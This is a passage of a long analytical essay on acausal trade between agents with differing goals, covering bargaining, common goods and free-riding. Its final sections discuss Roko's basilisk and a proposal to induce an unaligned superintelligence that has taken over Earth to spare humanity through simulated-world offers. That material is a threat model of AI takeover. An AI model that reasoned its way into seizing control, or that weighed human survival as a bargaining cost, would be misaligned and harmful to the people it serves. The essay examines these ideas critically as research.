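Oesterheld cites experiments by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana. People tended to support a change if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty or economic development had a much less consistent effect. If other evolved species are like us in this respect, their far values could be concentrated on a few things. Oesterheld treats the result as tentative. The participants may have cared about moral behaviour only because they expected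 it to make people better off, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would disagree about what moral behaviour involves.

Culture produces clusters too, but they may be local. On Earth, many people hold the moral views of the Bible or of the Quran, but few hold an even mixture of the two. Oesterheld thinks this is partly an accident of which ideas were historically combined. In a large enough multiverse, some civilisations will have had different histories and will hold the mixtures that are rare here. Culture could therefore reduce the variety of goals on each planet without reducing it much across the multiverse.

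Agents that cooperate with distant strangers might be less varied than agents in general. In surveys of LessWrong users, taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem was about ten times as popular as taking both. Members of that community and related ones are also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Oesterheld regards this as weak evidence about cooperators elsewhere, because early adopters of an idea often differ from later ones, as computer users in 1970 differed from those today.

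Simple goals may be more common than complicated ones, though we can't work out how much more common from description length alone. Designers may also narrow the range of goals, since Armstrong points out that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific goals in mind, and will probably aim at a narrow target. He also expects human goals to be the easiest for us to understand and put into a machine. But human goals are already very diverse, and include those of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists.

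Agents with different final goals may still pursue similar intermediate ones, a pattern Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*. For example, surviving usually helps an agent achieve its long-term goals, whatever they are. But this gives distant agents little to trade, because each wants *itself* to survive and neither can affect the other's survival. Convergence can still make agents better at helping each other. Oesterheld notes that money and political influence are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that has gathered them for its own goals can easily use them for another agent's.

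### Artificial agents

Artificial agents could vary far more in their goals than evolved ones. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation. He thinks it would be easier to build one that maximises paperclips than one with human-like values. Oesterheld says an AI's values may differ from its makers' because it may be hard to program it to share their goals. He also says that most of the agents who cooperate across the multiverse may be AIs or computer emulations of brains. In that case, evolution would be a poor guide to what most of your partners want.

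Agents with widely different goals may also continue to differ. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its present final goals, because its future self won't pursue them if it no longer has them. He describes an exception that could help trade. If others can see an agent's goals, it may lose good deals because they don't trust it, so it might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments. Distant agents can't inspect its goals, but those that can predict its behaviour might give it the same incentive.

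*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also lists several reasons to expect less scatter in agents' goals, without claiming that any is likely. An AI with goals compatible with ours may be no harder to build than any other kind, and almost all developers would prefer to build one. The most practical way to build an intelligent agent might be to copy an evolved brain or to simulate evolution. It might also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. The post adds that if simple goals are easier to build, as Bostrom says, then intelligence and goals are quite strongly related. AIs whose designers failed to give them the intended goals might still have goals similar to one another's.

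The damage that AIs with scattered goals would do to trade depends on their share of the population. Suppose that evolved agents are divided equally among ten goals and that AIs are spread evenly over a billion others. If half of all agents are AIs, the effective number of types is only 40. If 99% are AIs, it is about 100,000. AIs might also control most of the resources, in which case their share of the population would understate their importance.

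Nobody knows these proportions, and some people conclude that we should ignore other agents' values until we do. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. If you had grown up on a planet where everyone shared your values, you might reasonably give little weight to any particular other value system. But people on Earth want many different things, so you have no special reason to think your own values are the common ones.

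### Why trade needs differences

The sceptic's argument depends on agents having different goals, but so does trade. In ordinary trade, people gain because they have different resources, tastes or needs. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes another kind, in which people with different moral views exchange goods or services so that each thinks the world has become better.

Oesterheld considers the possibility that there is nothing of this kind to trade. Some moral realists believe that every rational agent who investigates morality will reach the same moral truths. If using the right decision theory is a large part of being rational, then perhaps all the agents who would cooperate with you already share your values.

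He gives three replies. First, agents don't need to find the one correct decision theory to cooperate, since several different theories recommend it. Second, people who reject causal decision theory don't seem to converge on the same values; his example is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, whose values differ significantly. Third, a decision theory is a way of achieving goals, not of choosing them. He illustrates this with a game like Hofstadter's in which all the players are pure sadists and the prizes are hours in which to torture someone. If their choices are sufficiently correlated, the sadists should cooperate, because each will get more hours to torture someone, but their decision theory gives them no reason to stop wanting to.

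Oesterheld allows that decision theories and values may be related in practice, but he thinks the connection is very unlikely to be strong enough to make cooperation much less important.

The orthogonality thesis therefore supports a premise of acausal trade, since it implies that agents who reason as you do can still want different things. If every agent shared your goals, you would gain nothing from trade, but you would be better off than if their goals differed. With Treutlein's square-root returns, each agent would then give you 1 unit of utility, compared with 0.1 when a hundred equally common types make the best deal they can.

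Some differences between agents leave no room for trade. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a highly intelligent species who care only about other Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so we cannot help them however willing they are to cooperate. He also imagines a civilisation of mathematicians who want new and interesting proofs and are better at finding them than anyone else in the multiverse. We could help them in principle, but they would probably already have found any proof we could find.

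Armstrong adds a stranger case in his series on acausal trade. Suppose an agent wants a large network in which every node knows the name of every other node. You could help by adding nodes if you lived nearby. But nodes you built in another universe wouldn't know the names of those in the agent's network, so they wouldn't make that network any larger.

Agents like these add to the list of possible goals, but they don't dilute trade among the other agents. No one has to set aside resources for them, because there is nothing those resources could provide that they want.

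### When desires cancel

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser want different things, but neither minds what the other makes in its own universe. Agents' desires can cancel only if some agents want less of what others want more of.

The extreme case is a pair of agents with exactly opposite utility functions, *u* and −*u*. These agents can't trade, because any deal that benefits one harms the other by the same amount. A *compromise utility function* is a weighted sum of utility functions that all the cooperating agents agree to maximise. If *u* and −*u* have equal weight, their sum is always zero, so it gives no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

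If every utility function in the class had an equally weighted opposite, the whole sum would be zero. The orthogonality thesis can make this seem plausible, because if an intelligent agent can want as many paperclips as possible, another can want as few as possible. But here too, we can't infer how common an agent is from the fact that it is possible.

Evolution gives some goals much more weight than their opposites. Animals that avoid injury and protect their young leave more descendants than animals that seek injury and attack their young. Design can have a similar effect, since far more people would try to build an AI that cures diseases than one that spreads them. Giving simpler goals more weight does less to favor one goal over its opposite, because "as few paperclips as possible" is no harder to describe than "as many paperclips as possible".

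Other desires may well cancel out. Oesterheld observes that many people like Marxism, the United States or Islam, and many others dislike them, so it isn't clear that a compromise would favour any of the three. Loyalty is similar. Two groups may both value it, but each wants loyalty to itself and may be pleased to see the other's members rebel.

Even without bias, desires would rarely balance exactly. Suppose each of a trillion agents is equally likely to want more of something or less of it. By chance, one side will typically outnumber the other by roughly a million. You can't use this, because you don't know which side is larger. But if you have good reason to think that 50.1% of them want more, you can expect that side to be larger by two billion. In a large population, even slight evidence about how agents get their goals can therefore matter a great deal.

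### Opponents who can still trade

Two agents are unlikely to disagree about everything, and if they agree about something, they can gain from trade even if they care about it much less than about what they disagree on.

Two agents live in separate universes, each of which already contains plenty of a good called A. The first agent values each unit of A at +3, and the second values it at −3. Both value each unit of another good, B, at +1. Each has enough resources to make one unit of A, destroy one unit of A or make one unit of B.

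If each agent pursues its own goals separately, the first makes a unit of A and the second destroys one. The total amount of A hasn't changed, so they both get 0. If they cooperate, each makes a unit of B, so there are two more units of B and each agent gets 2.

They gain from this deal only because they disagree about A. The table shows what happens if we change only the second agent's opinion of A.

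| Second agent's value for A | Working separately (first, second) | Both making B (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| +3 | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |

If the second agent doesn't care about A, it makes B anyway, so the first agent would lose by giving up A. If both agents want A, they both make it and don't need a deal. Their efforts cancel out only if they have opposed desires about A, in which case both can stop without losing anything and do something useful instead.

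They may still be tempted to break the deal. If the first agent makes B while the second destroys a unit of A, the first gets −2 and the second gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each agent's choice is equally likely to be matched by the other whether it cooperates or defects, cooperating is better only when that probability is above three quarters. If they valued A at +300 and −300 instead, the probability would have to be above 99.6%, so agents with strongly opposed desires can still gain from a deal, but only if their decisions are very closely linked.

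The two sides don't have to be the same size. Suppose there are 100 agents, 75 like the first and 25 like the second. If they all pursue their own goals, they make 75 units of A and destroy 25, for a net increase of 50. Each agent in the majority gets 150 and each in the minority gets −150. The majority would not agree to a deal in which everyone makes only B, since each of them would then get just 100. But suppose the 25 who were destroying A and 25 of those who were making it switch to B. The net increase in A is still 50, but there are also 50 units of B, so every agent gains 50.

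Armstrong's series on acausal trade includes a post on which utility functions are easy to trade with. He calls two functions *opposed* if each agent would rather its partner maximised nothing than a mixture of the two. At least one of them must then have what he calls a *negative side*, meaning that actions in a causally disconnected place can lower it. The agents who disagree about A both have negative sides, but neither objects to an equal mixture of their functions, because the +3 and −3 cancel and leave a function that values only B.

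If two agents' utility functions really are opposed, Armstrong thinks they may have only restraint to offer each other. He gives the example of agents who want humans to flourish but define flourishing so differently that one side's ideal includes what the other would call suffering. Suppose each side gains 1 unit by pursuing its own ideal and loses 3 when the other side does the same. Each ends up with −2 if both pursue their ideals and 0 if neither does. Restraint helps because each ideal does more harm to the other side than good to its own. With exact opposites, the harm and the good would be equal, and neither side would gain from a truce unless it had some other use for its resources.

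### Pascal's many gods

One worry about acausal trade is that for any agent who would reward an action, there is another who would reward the opposite. This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The wager usually assumes that God's reward is infinite, and the objection is that other gods might offer the same reward for a different faith.

Defenders of the wager commonly reply that the gods are not all equally probable. A god for whom there is some evidence, or a long tradition of belief, deserves more credence than one a philosopher has just invented. If several gods offer infinite rewards, you should choose the most probable. Another reply is that the wager still gives you a reason to believe in *some* god, even if not in any particular one. Critics answer that a god might prefer honest doubters.

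The reply about unequal probabilities also works for acausal trade, and in one respect it works better. An infinite reward has infinite expected value at any probability above zero, so Pascal's defender needs an extra rule to prefer a probable god to an improbable one. Trading partners offer finite rewards, so their probabilities directly affect the expected value of trading with them. This makes partners with opposed desires less likely to cancel out than Pascal's gods, but it also means that an improbable partner, unlike an improbable god, can be worth almost nothing.

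Pascal's gods are also usually rivals. At most one exists, and each may demand that you reject the others. In a large universe, a great many trading partners can exist at once, and most won't mind if you help the others.

The analogy is closest when trade works by prediction, because two civilisations that disagree about the apple might make you equally good and equally likely offers for opposite actions.

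In evidential cooperation, though, agents with opposite desires can still respond to you in the same way. If two agents who disagree about A reason alike, one's decision to make B is evidence that the other will make B too. Agents who become *less* likely to help you when you cooperate could cancel this reason for cooperating, but there would have to be many of them, and Oesterheld expects few. The orthogonality thesis allows for agents whose final goal is to reward people who refuse to cooperate, but it gives us no reason to think they are as common as agents who want something done and will do something in return.

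## Trading with the whole class instead of one partner

An averaged model of its possible partners may be all an agent needs for trade. If it can work out what the class as a whole would like, it can act on that without knowing anything about particular members. This may answer a sceptic in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, who held that an agent could at best model some averaged distribution of possible partners and took this as a reason to expect trade to fail.

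### From partners to goods

Fox comes close to this idea when he proposes weighting favours by the probability that each partner exists. He expects what the traders give and receive to balance well enough for them to benefit, at least as intelligence grows without limit.

How well his rule works depends on how much an agent gives up to help others. The rule is exactly right under Armstrong's cost formula, allocates too much help to unlikely types in Treutlein's square-root example, and is usually a mistake when each unit of help requires the same sacrifice.

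Fox's rule also deals with partners one at a time. With a million equally likely types, an agent following it has to work out and carry out a million tiny favours. The alternative is to weight goods instead of partners. For each good it could make, the agent multiplies the weight of each type that wants the good by how much that type wants it, then adds up the results.

Suppose one type has a weight of 5% and values good A at 10 per unit. Other types with a combined weight of 80% value good B at 1 per unit, but none of them has a weight above 0.01%. On average, a unit of A is worth 0.5 to an agent picked at random and a unit of B is worth 0.8, so B is the better good to make. An agent who looked only for its best single partner would make A, because the first type is at least 500 times as likely a partner as any of the types that value B.

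### What an acausal economy would value

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that a civilisation should ask what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and produce that, because many others will then reward it at the same time. He considers this more efficient than trading in pairs, as in the usual story where one civilisation cares about animal welfare, another wants beautiful paperclips, and each does something for the other.

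Critch thinks some ideas about as simple as paperclips would appeal to far more civilisations than paperclips do. His main candidate is respect for boundaries such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. On a cosmic scale, this would mean that no civilisation should fill another's region with copies of itself without permission. Critch adds that civilisations can partly shape what is valued in the economy by supporting a norm or refusing certain kinds of trade, and he thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something like this.

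Critch uses Payor's Lemma, a short result in the logic of provability, to argue that such norms don't need the same endless regress as trade between two agents. He doesn't spell out how the lemma would apply to a large group, but one way is to let *x* be the statement that every civilisation following a certain rule supports some norm. The rule is to support the norm if you can prove that "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true".

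1. If *x* is true, the conditional is true, because a conditional with a true conclusion always is.
2. So anyone who has a proof of *x* can extend it into a proof of the conditional.
3. If the conditional is provable, every civilisation following the rule supports the norm, which makes *x* true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
5. This is the conditional itself, and the steps so far prove it, so it is provable.
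6. By step 3, *x* is true.

No civilisation has to simulate another or know which others exist. But the argument covers only civilisations that follow the rule, and it doesn't establish how many do. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* also objects that searching for proofs is intractable in practice, and that nobody knows how to extend such arguments far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

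### Guessing the most common answer

In a later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch explains why a class might be easier to predict than its members. Suppose you have to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but you haven't agreed on a time or place, and you both know that every phone in the city is down. Critch expects you to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. This is a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Then suppose ten strangers are in the same position, and everyone is trying to join the largest group. Critch thinks you will become more confident about the Eiffel Tower, because individual quirks matter less in a larger group.

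The statistics support him. If 60% of people would give a certain answer to a yes-or-no question, you have a 60% chance of correctly predicting one person's answer, but about a 98% chance of correctly predicting the majority answer among 101 people.

Critch describes a second effect that strengthens the first. Walking across Paris takes effort, so some people will stay at home if they doubt that anyone else will turn up. A larger group makes each person more confident, so more people go, which raises everyone's confidence further. This only happens if people are confident enough at the start. He applies the idea to a hypothetical survey in which members of every kind of civilisation have to call some behaviour good or bad, and all try to give the most common answer. He stresses that being the most common answer does not make it right.

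The survey is also limited as a guide to trade, because people meeting in Paris want to come once they know the others are coming, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would still rather keep their resources when the others give theirs. Civilisations can use a Schelling point to choose which good to make, but they still need correlation or prediction as a reason to make it.

It is also unclear whom to survey. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* points out that if we judge others' success by the standards of a civilisation like ours, they may judge our success by the standards of one like theirs. The commenter adds that if we weight the population by the resources each member controls, we should give more weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planets.

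One commenter raises similar doubts about *Acausal normalcy*. The commenter imagines that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us. There would then be a norm against them that human moral philosophy would never have discovered. The commenter also thinks that humans may not be advanced enough for others to take into account, or that our treatment of animals may already count as defection.

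Another commenter worries that the more powerful a civilisation is, the less reason it has to cooperate, though few can be sure where they rank. A powerless civilisation would happily cooperate to avoid being crushed, whereas one that knew it was the most powerful of all would probably have no interest in cooperating. The commenter is inclined to give the norms of powerful beings more weight, but a little less than in proportion to their power.

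### One sum for everyone

One reader of the essay asked why civilisations would use norms when they could merge their utility functions into one and all maximise that. Oesterheld proposes something similar. Utility functions have no natural unit, so he suggests putting them on a common scale, or *normalising* them, and adding them up into a compromise utility function.

Treutlein shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum if they want a *Pareto optimal* outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Suppose two agents in different universes divide their resources between goals A and B but weight them differently. A small shift of resources trades one unit of A for one of B in the first universe, and one unit of A for three of B in the second. If the second universe gives up one unit of A for three of B, and the first gives up two units of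 B for two of A, the total rises by one unit of A and one of B. Gains like this are available whenever the rates differ. An agent that maximises a weighted sum keeps shifting resources until its rate matches its weights, so the rates are equal only if everyone uses the same weights.

This doesn't determine which weights the agents should use. One way to set them is to normalise each utility function so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Treutlein argues against choosing the compromise by any such method, because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise.

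An example with three agents shows how this can happen. Ada wants good X, while Ben and Cleo both want good Y. Each has 10 units of resources in a separate universe. In Ada's universe, a unit of resources makes 1 X or 2 Y. In the other two, it makes 2 X or 1 Y.

| Arrangement | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Normalised sum | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 20 | 30 | 30 |

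The three universes could make at most 50 X or 40 Y. After normalisation, each X adds 0.02 to the total, while each Y adds 0.05, split equally between Ben and Cleo. Making Y therefore adds more to the total in every universe, even the two that are better at making X, so Ada ends up with nothing. She would refuse, although another deal would give all three of them 10 more than they would have without a deal.

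The Nash bargaining solution selects that deal because it has the largest product of gains of any deal that leaves everyone better off. The gains are 10, 10 and 10, so the product is 1,000. If Ben and Cleo spent a little less on X, the gains might be 6, 12 and 12, with a product of 864. Nobody has to normalise the utilities, because multiplying Ada's by a thousand would multiply every product by a thousand, and the same deal would still have the largest. For the same reason, Ada can't get a better deal by exaggerating how much she cares.

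The result about weighted sums still holds. The Nash deal maximises the plain sum of the three utilities at 80, but so does the deal that leaves Ada with nothing, because a unit of resources in Ben's universe adds 2 to the sum whether he makes X or Y. When trade-offs are constant, as they are here, agents can agree on the weights and still need to bargain over how much each gets.

They also have to choose the same bargaining rule. Treutlein reviews an alternative to Nash's, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In this example, Ada would get 25 and the other two would get 27.5 each.

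### Groups that would do better alone

A deal can benefit everyone in the class and still fail because some members would do even better without the rest. Treutlein calls a deal *coalitionally stable* if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. The Nash bargaining solution isn't always stable in this sense.

Suppose two agents have 15 units of resources each and a third has none. A unit is worth 1 to an agent who keeps it and 2 to an agent who receives it from someone else. Without a deal, they get 15, 15 and 0. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, which raises each of them by 10, to 25, 25 and 10. But the first two could get 30 each by trading only with each other. The third agent contributes nothing and gets a share only because the product would be zero if it gained nothing.

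Oesterheld's warning against excluding agents who can't repay you is weaker here, because a rule that excludes only agents without resources doesn't threaten the first two agents. But if they don't yet know which of the three they will be, they have a reason to include the third.

Treutlein proves that when utilities are additive, a stable deal always exists if any group that leaves the deal expects the worst response from the remaining agents. He considers only responses that would be Pareto optimal for those remaining agents, so they can't simply make threats. In the example, the deal that gives the agents 30, 30 and 0 is stable.

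He also finds that there may be no stable deal if those left behind go back to pursuing their own goals. This can happen when two agents cooperate in a way that harms a third. Suppose two agents can each make either a private good worth 3 to itself or a shared good worth 2 to each of them. If both make the shared good, each gets 4 instead of 3. If a third agent hates the shared good and has little to offer them for stopping, no stable deal leaves it as well off as it was before anyone cooperated.

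If groups leave whenever it benefits them, the class is harder to treat as a single partner, because an agent has to guess which coalition it belongs to as well as what the whole class wants. Treutlein says this would make evidential cooperation even more complicated to implement.

### A good that everyone values a little

Bargaining is easiest when everyone wants some of the same things. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, each with one unit of resources. Each can make either a private good worth 1 to itself and nothing to anyone else, or a common good worth 0.001 to every agent. No agent would make the common good just for its own benefit, since it would give up 1 to get 0.001. But if everyone makes it, each agent gets 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 instead of 1. This gain is the same even if every agent has different private goals.

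Forethought's essay on moral public goods, co-written by Tom Davidson, gives a larger example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", which is something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values consensium a thousandth as much as their own simulations. But if they all choose consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

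The essay contrasts this with deals in which each side adjusts what it makes to suit the other. If two agents with linear values make such a deal, each can at best get nearly everything it wants in both galaxies, which at most doubles its utility. Making everyone a hundred times better off would require something close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, which is much harder to find than a good that everybody values slightly.

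The calculation changes in evidential cooperation because other agents of your type may also make things you value. Forethought says you should compare the number of correlated agents who share your common values with the number who share your private ones. The table makes this comparison for the 10,000 agents, assuming that their types are equally common and agents of the same type value each other's private goods as much as their own.

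| Types | Agents with your private goal | Your utility if all make private goods | Your utility if all make the common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With ten types, making the common good leaves you much worse off, because a thousand other universes are already working for your private goal or close to it. With 10,000 types, it makes you ten times better off. In general, the common good is worth making if your own type's weight is less than the value you place on that good relative to a private one, which here is 0.001. So for this kind of trade, step 3 of the dilution argument, that no type has appreciable weight, is a reason for cooperating. Forethought's authors disagree among themselves about how often agents who reason alike also share private values, and therefore about how large the gains would be.

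Working out what to make may also take less work, since an agent only has to identify a common good once instead of investigating every type. But identifying one thing that a thousand types want may be harder than identifying what one type wants.

Weak correlation raises the number of agents required. If making the common good raises each other agent's chance of making it by only one percentage point, you can expect about 100 more of the 10,000 to make it. Their contributions and yours would be worth only about 0.1 to you, so you should keep your private good. You would need about 100,000 agents to break even.

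Unequal power has a similar effect. Suppose private goods are valuable only to whoever makes them, and one agent controls 1% of all the resources. If everyone made the common good, this agent would get a tenth of what it could have made for itself, so it would refuse. It would still gain if it had to give less than about a tenth of its resources while everyone else gave everything. This supports the commenter's view that powerful civilisations would cooperate less, but it also suggests that the others could keep them in the deal by asking them for less.

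The gains also depend on how people's preferences work. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to causes they share with others, however much good each dollar does. Such people would spend no more on the common good even if coordination made it ten thousand times cheaper. Smaller groups may also prefer their own common goods. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as consensium, joining with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much as joining with all ten billion people on Earth. And what everyone agrees on might not be worth much to you. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers and leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves.

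### Samples and free-riders

An agent can learn about a class by examining some of its members, but trade might not survive this. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), Davidson suggests that if our world is a simulation, acausal traders will want to learn from it who gains power here and what they value. A commenter objects that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample and base its trades on the statistics. Each civilisation then has an incentive to *free-ride*, accepting what others give without giving anything itself, and trade may break down.

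Suppose you find that 90% of the civilisations in your sample are generous, so you help the whole class, including the 10% that aren't. If one generous civilisation outside your sample becomes selfish, it saves its resources and your statistics stay the same.

The reply in the thread is that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times, because more civilisations means more simulators. Civilisations could then reward only those that they see rewarding others. Suppose a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient. A civilisation that rewards the million it simulates gives up 1 million units and receives about 3 million, which it would lose if it stopped giving. These figures are the same whether there are a billion civilisations or 10³⁰, so the size of the class doesn't by itself make free-riding worthwhile.

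But the reply assumes that civilisations simulate others that really exist. If they pick from a list of possible civilisations, and only one in a thousand exists, each real one will appear in about a thousand simulations instead of a million. If only one in 10³⁰ exists, almost none will appear in any. This is the dilution argument again, and the same answer applies. In a large enough universe, most civilisations that a good simulator would produce exist somewhere, probably many times over.

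Checking is also harder than the reply suggests. To see whether a civilisation rewards those it simulates, you may have to reproduce its million simulations inside yours. Doing this for a million civilisations would take a trillion inner simulations, each of which might contain more, though proofs or rougher models could avoid some of this work. The rule also has to take into account the reason for a refusal, because a civilisation that rightly refuses to reward a free-rider may look like a free-rider to someone who sees only the refusal. And a civilisation too complex for anyone else to simulate could take favours with no risk of being noticed.

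Another proposal in the thread is to insert your universe into one of the simulations run by a civilisation you are simulating, so that trade runs both ways. This doesn't seem to be enough, because the real civilisation still chooses its own sample, which probably doesn't include you.

Free-riding remains a problem even among people who can sign contracts. Forethought models a contract in which everyone who signs pays $1 towards a common good, but only if at least 90% of the population signs. If there are 100 million people, and each values a dollar spent on the common good at 0.001% of a dollar spent on themselves, a successful contract would be worth $900 to each person. In the model, the contract has only a 0.001% chance of succeeding, because everyone hopes that enough others will sign without them.

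Evidential cooperation avoids this temptation among agents whose choices are closely correlated, because an agent that decides to free-ride should expect the others to do the same. The agents use a sample only to learn what the class wants, not to check who has been generous, so a small random sample is enough. A random sample of 1,000 civilisations would show, to within about three percentage points, what share of all civilisations value some good, however many civilisations there are.

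## Two disputed cases: a threat from an imagined agent, and an offer to an AI

The dilution argument starts from an agent that can't identify any particular partner. Two well-known cases, one a threat and the other an offer, do involve a particular partner. Critics have answered both by pointing to all the other agents who might want something else.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko Mijic described a future superintelligence, benevolent in other respects, that would punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't worked to build it. The punishment would come too late to change what they had done, but foreseeing it might lead them to help. People who had never heard of the idea would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare. Eliezer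 Yudkowsky, who founded the site, rejected the argument but banned discussion of it for five years, because he didn't want readers to obsess over it and worried that some version of it might work.

A common reply to the basilisk's threat is that countless other possible agents would demand something different. Some LessWrong users, for example, imagined a rival superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the basilisk. This reply can rely on cancellation or on dilution, depending on what the rivals want.

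Suppose the basilisk has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, its punishment would be as bad as losing 10¹⁵ units of utility, and helping it takes 100 units of effort. The expected punishment is 1,000 units, so helping seems worthwhile. Now add an equally likely rival that punishes people who *do* help. The expected punishment is now 1,000 units either way, so not helping is better because it saves the effort. The two threats cancel in this way only if their probabilities are fairly close. If the rival is less than 90% as likely as the basilisk, helping is still the better choice.

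Other rivals might punish you for failing to work on some unrelated project. If a million of them share the one-in-a-trillion chance equally, obeying any one of them saves you only 0.001 units. This dilution occurs only if the rivals and the basilisk are competing guesses about a single future AI. If each had its own one-in-a-trillion chance, obeying the basilisk would still save you 1,000 units, though you couldn't obey the others as well.

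Dilution is also a weak defence because the imagined punishment can be arbitrarily large. If it were a million times worse, the expected loss would be 1,000 units again.

### Refusing to reward threats

A better reply works even if the AI has no rivals. Yudkowsky argued that once the AI existed, it would have no incentive to punish anyone, since punishment can't change the past. Roko tried to avoid this problem by assuming that both the AI and its victims use timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The AI might then punish people who didn't help, because having that policy makes people help. But the same logic gives people a reason to adopt a policy of refusing, and an AI that foresees their refusal gains nothing by threatening them.

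Some agents might be stubborn, carrying out threats even when the target refuses to give in. Suppose giving in to a threat loses you 10 units and being punished loses you 100. Every potential blackmailer has a reason to threaten you if you always give in, but only the stubborn ones will if you always refuse, so refusing is better as long as fewer than one in ten are stubborn. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, thinks rewarding stubbornness would also encourage other agents to make themselves stubborn.

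Yudkowsky added that humans don't know enough about the future agent for this kind of blackmail to work. People can imagine a vengeful AI, but they can't predict a real one well enough for its actual policy to affect what they do now.

Critch goes further and believes that no powerful *information hazard* (an idea that harms people who learn of it) in acausal trade stands up to careful reasoning. He has heard of people whose mental health suffered from thinking about the subject, but he blames the way others presented it, especially their focus on the worst possible trades with a single partner. His view is a judgement based on long thought, not a proof, and it is more plausible if rational agents do refuse threats.

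### Ten planets for sparing the Earth

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes an offer instead of a threat. In its scenario, humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, settle a large part of the universe, and then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and commits to leaving people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, it gets ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on. The AI must commit before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

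An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it loses one planet by sparing humanity if Earth is real and gains ten if Earth is simulated. On these figures, it should spare us if it thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that it is in a simulation.

The number of simulations matters less than it seems, because an AI that maximises expected paperclips wouldn't care whether humans gave ten planets to each of a million AIs or ten million planets to one. Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run many simulations in case the AI reasons less systematically and is swayed by the thought that it is probably in a simulation. In effect, humans in worlds where things go well are giving AIs planets in exchange for sparing humans in worlds where things go badly.

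The offer makes sense only to people who value saving the Earth more than using a few extra planets. Soares doubts that the survivors would want to hand over the planets. Matolcsi replies that some people certainly would, himself included, and that they could use their own share of the resources. Commenters point out that nobody today can bind their descendants to do this. If the chance that the descendants will do so is only one half, the offer has to be twice as large.

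### How many worlds succeed

The amount that must be offered to the AI also depends on how common successful civilisations are. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources. He thinks sparing humanity would probably still take few enough resources if the true figure were one in a thousand. A third commenter puts the chance of building an AI that shares its makers' goals at about 10%, give or take a factor of ten.

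Soares thinks we can't infer the number of successful worlds from our own uncertainty. He has in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. You might give humanity a 20% chance of success because you don't know how hard the problem is. But if it is too hard for us, we will fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present, and almost nobody will be left to give the AI what it was offered.

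He estimates that if success required 75 independent coin tosses to go the right way, the survivors couldn't secure a single star for the others even by giving up everything they had. The probability of all 75 going the right way is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². The table shows the share of their resources the survivors would have to give up, calculated from this probability and assuming that all worlds have equal resources and that the AI values each star equally.

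| Successful worlds for each failed world | To buy one star | To make up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| One in a thousand | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | ten times all they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | all they have | far more than they have |

The last column accounts for delay, because sparing humanity may slow the AI down and some galaxies move out of reach every year. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He then allows for competition from aliens and puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million, the figure in the table. A delay can therefore matter far more than the loss of a planet or even a star.

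Matolcsi and Greenblatt argue that success can't be as rare as 2⁻⁷⁵ if Soares's work is worth doing. A tiny quantum event before he was born could have prevented him from existing. If his existence lowers the risk of disaster by even one in ten billion, one such event changes the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt concedes that trade would still be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived.

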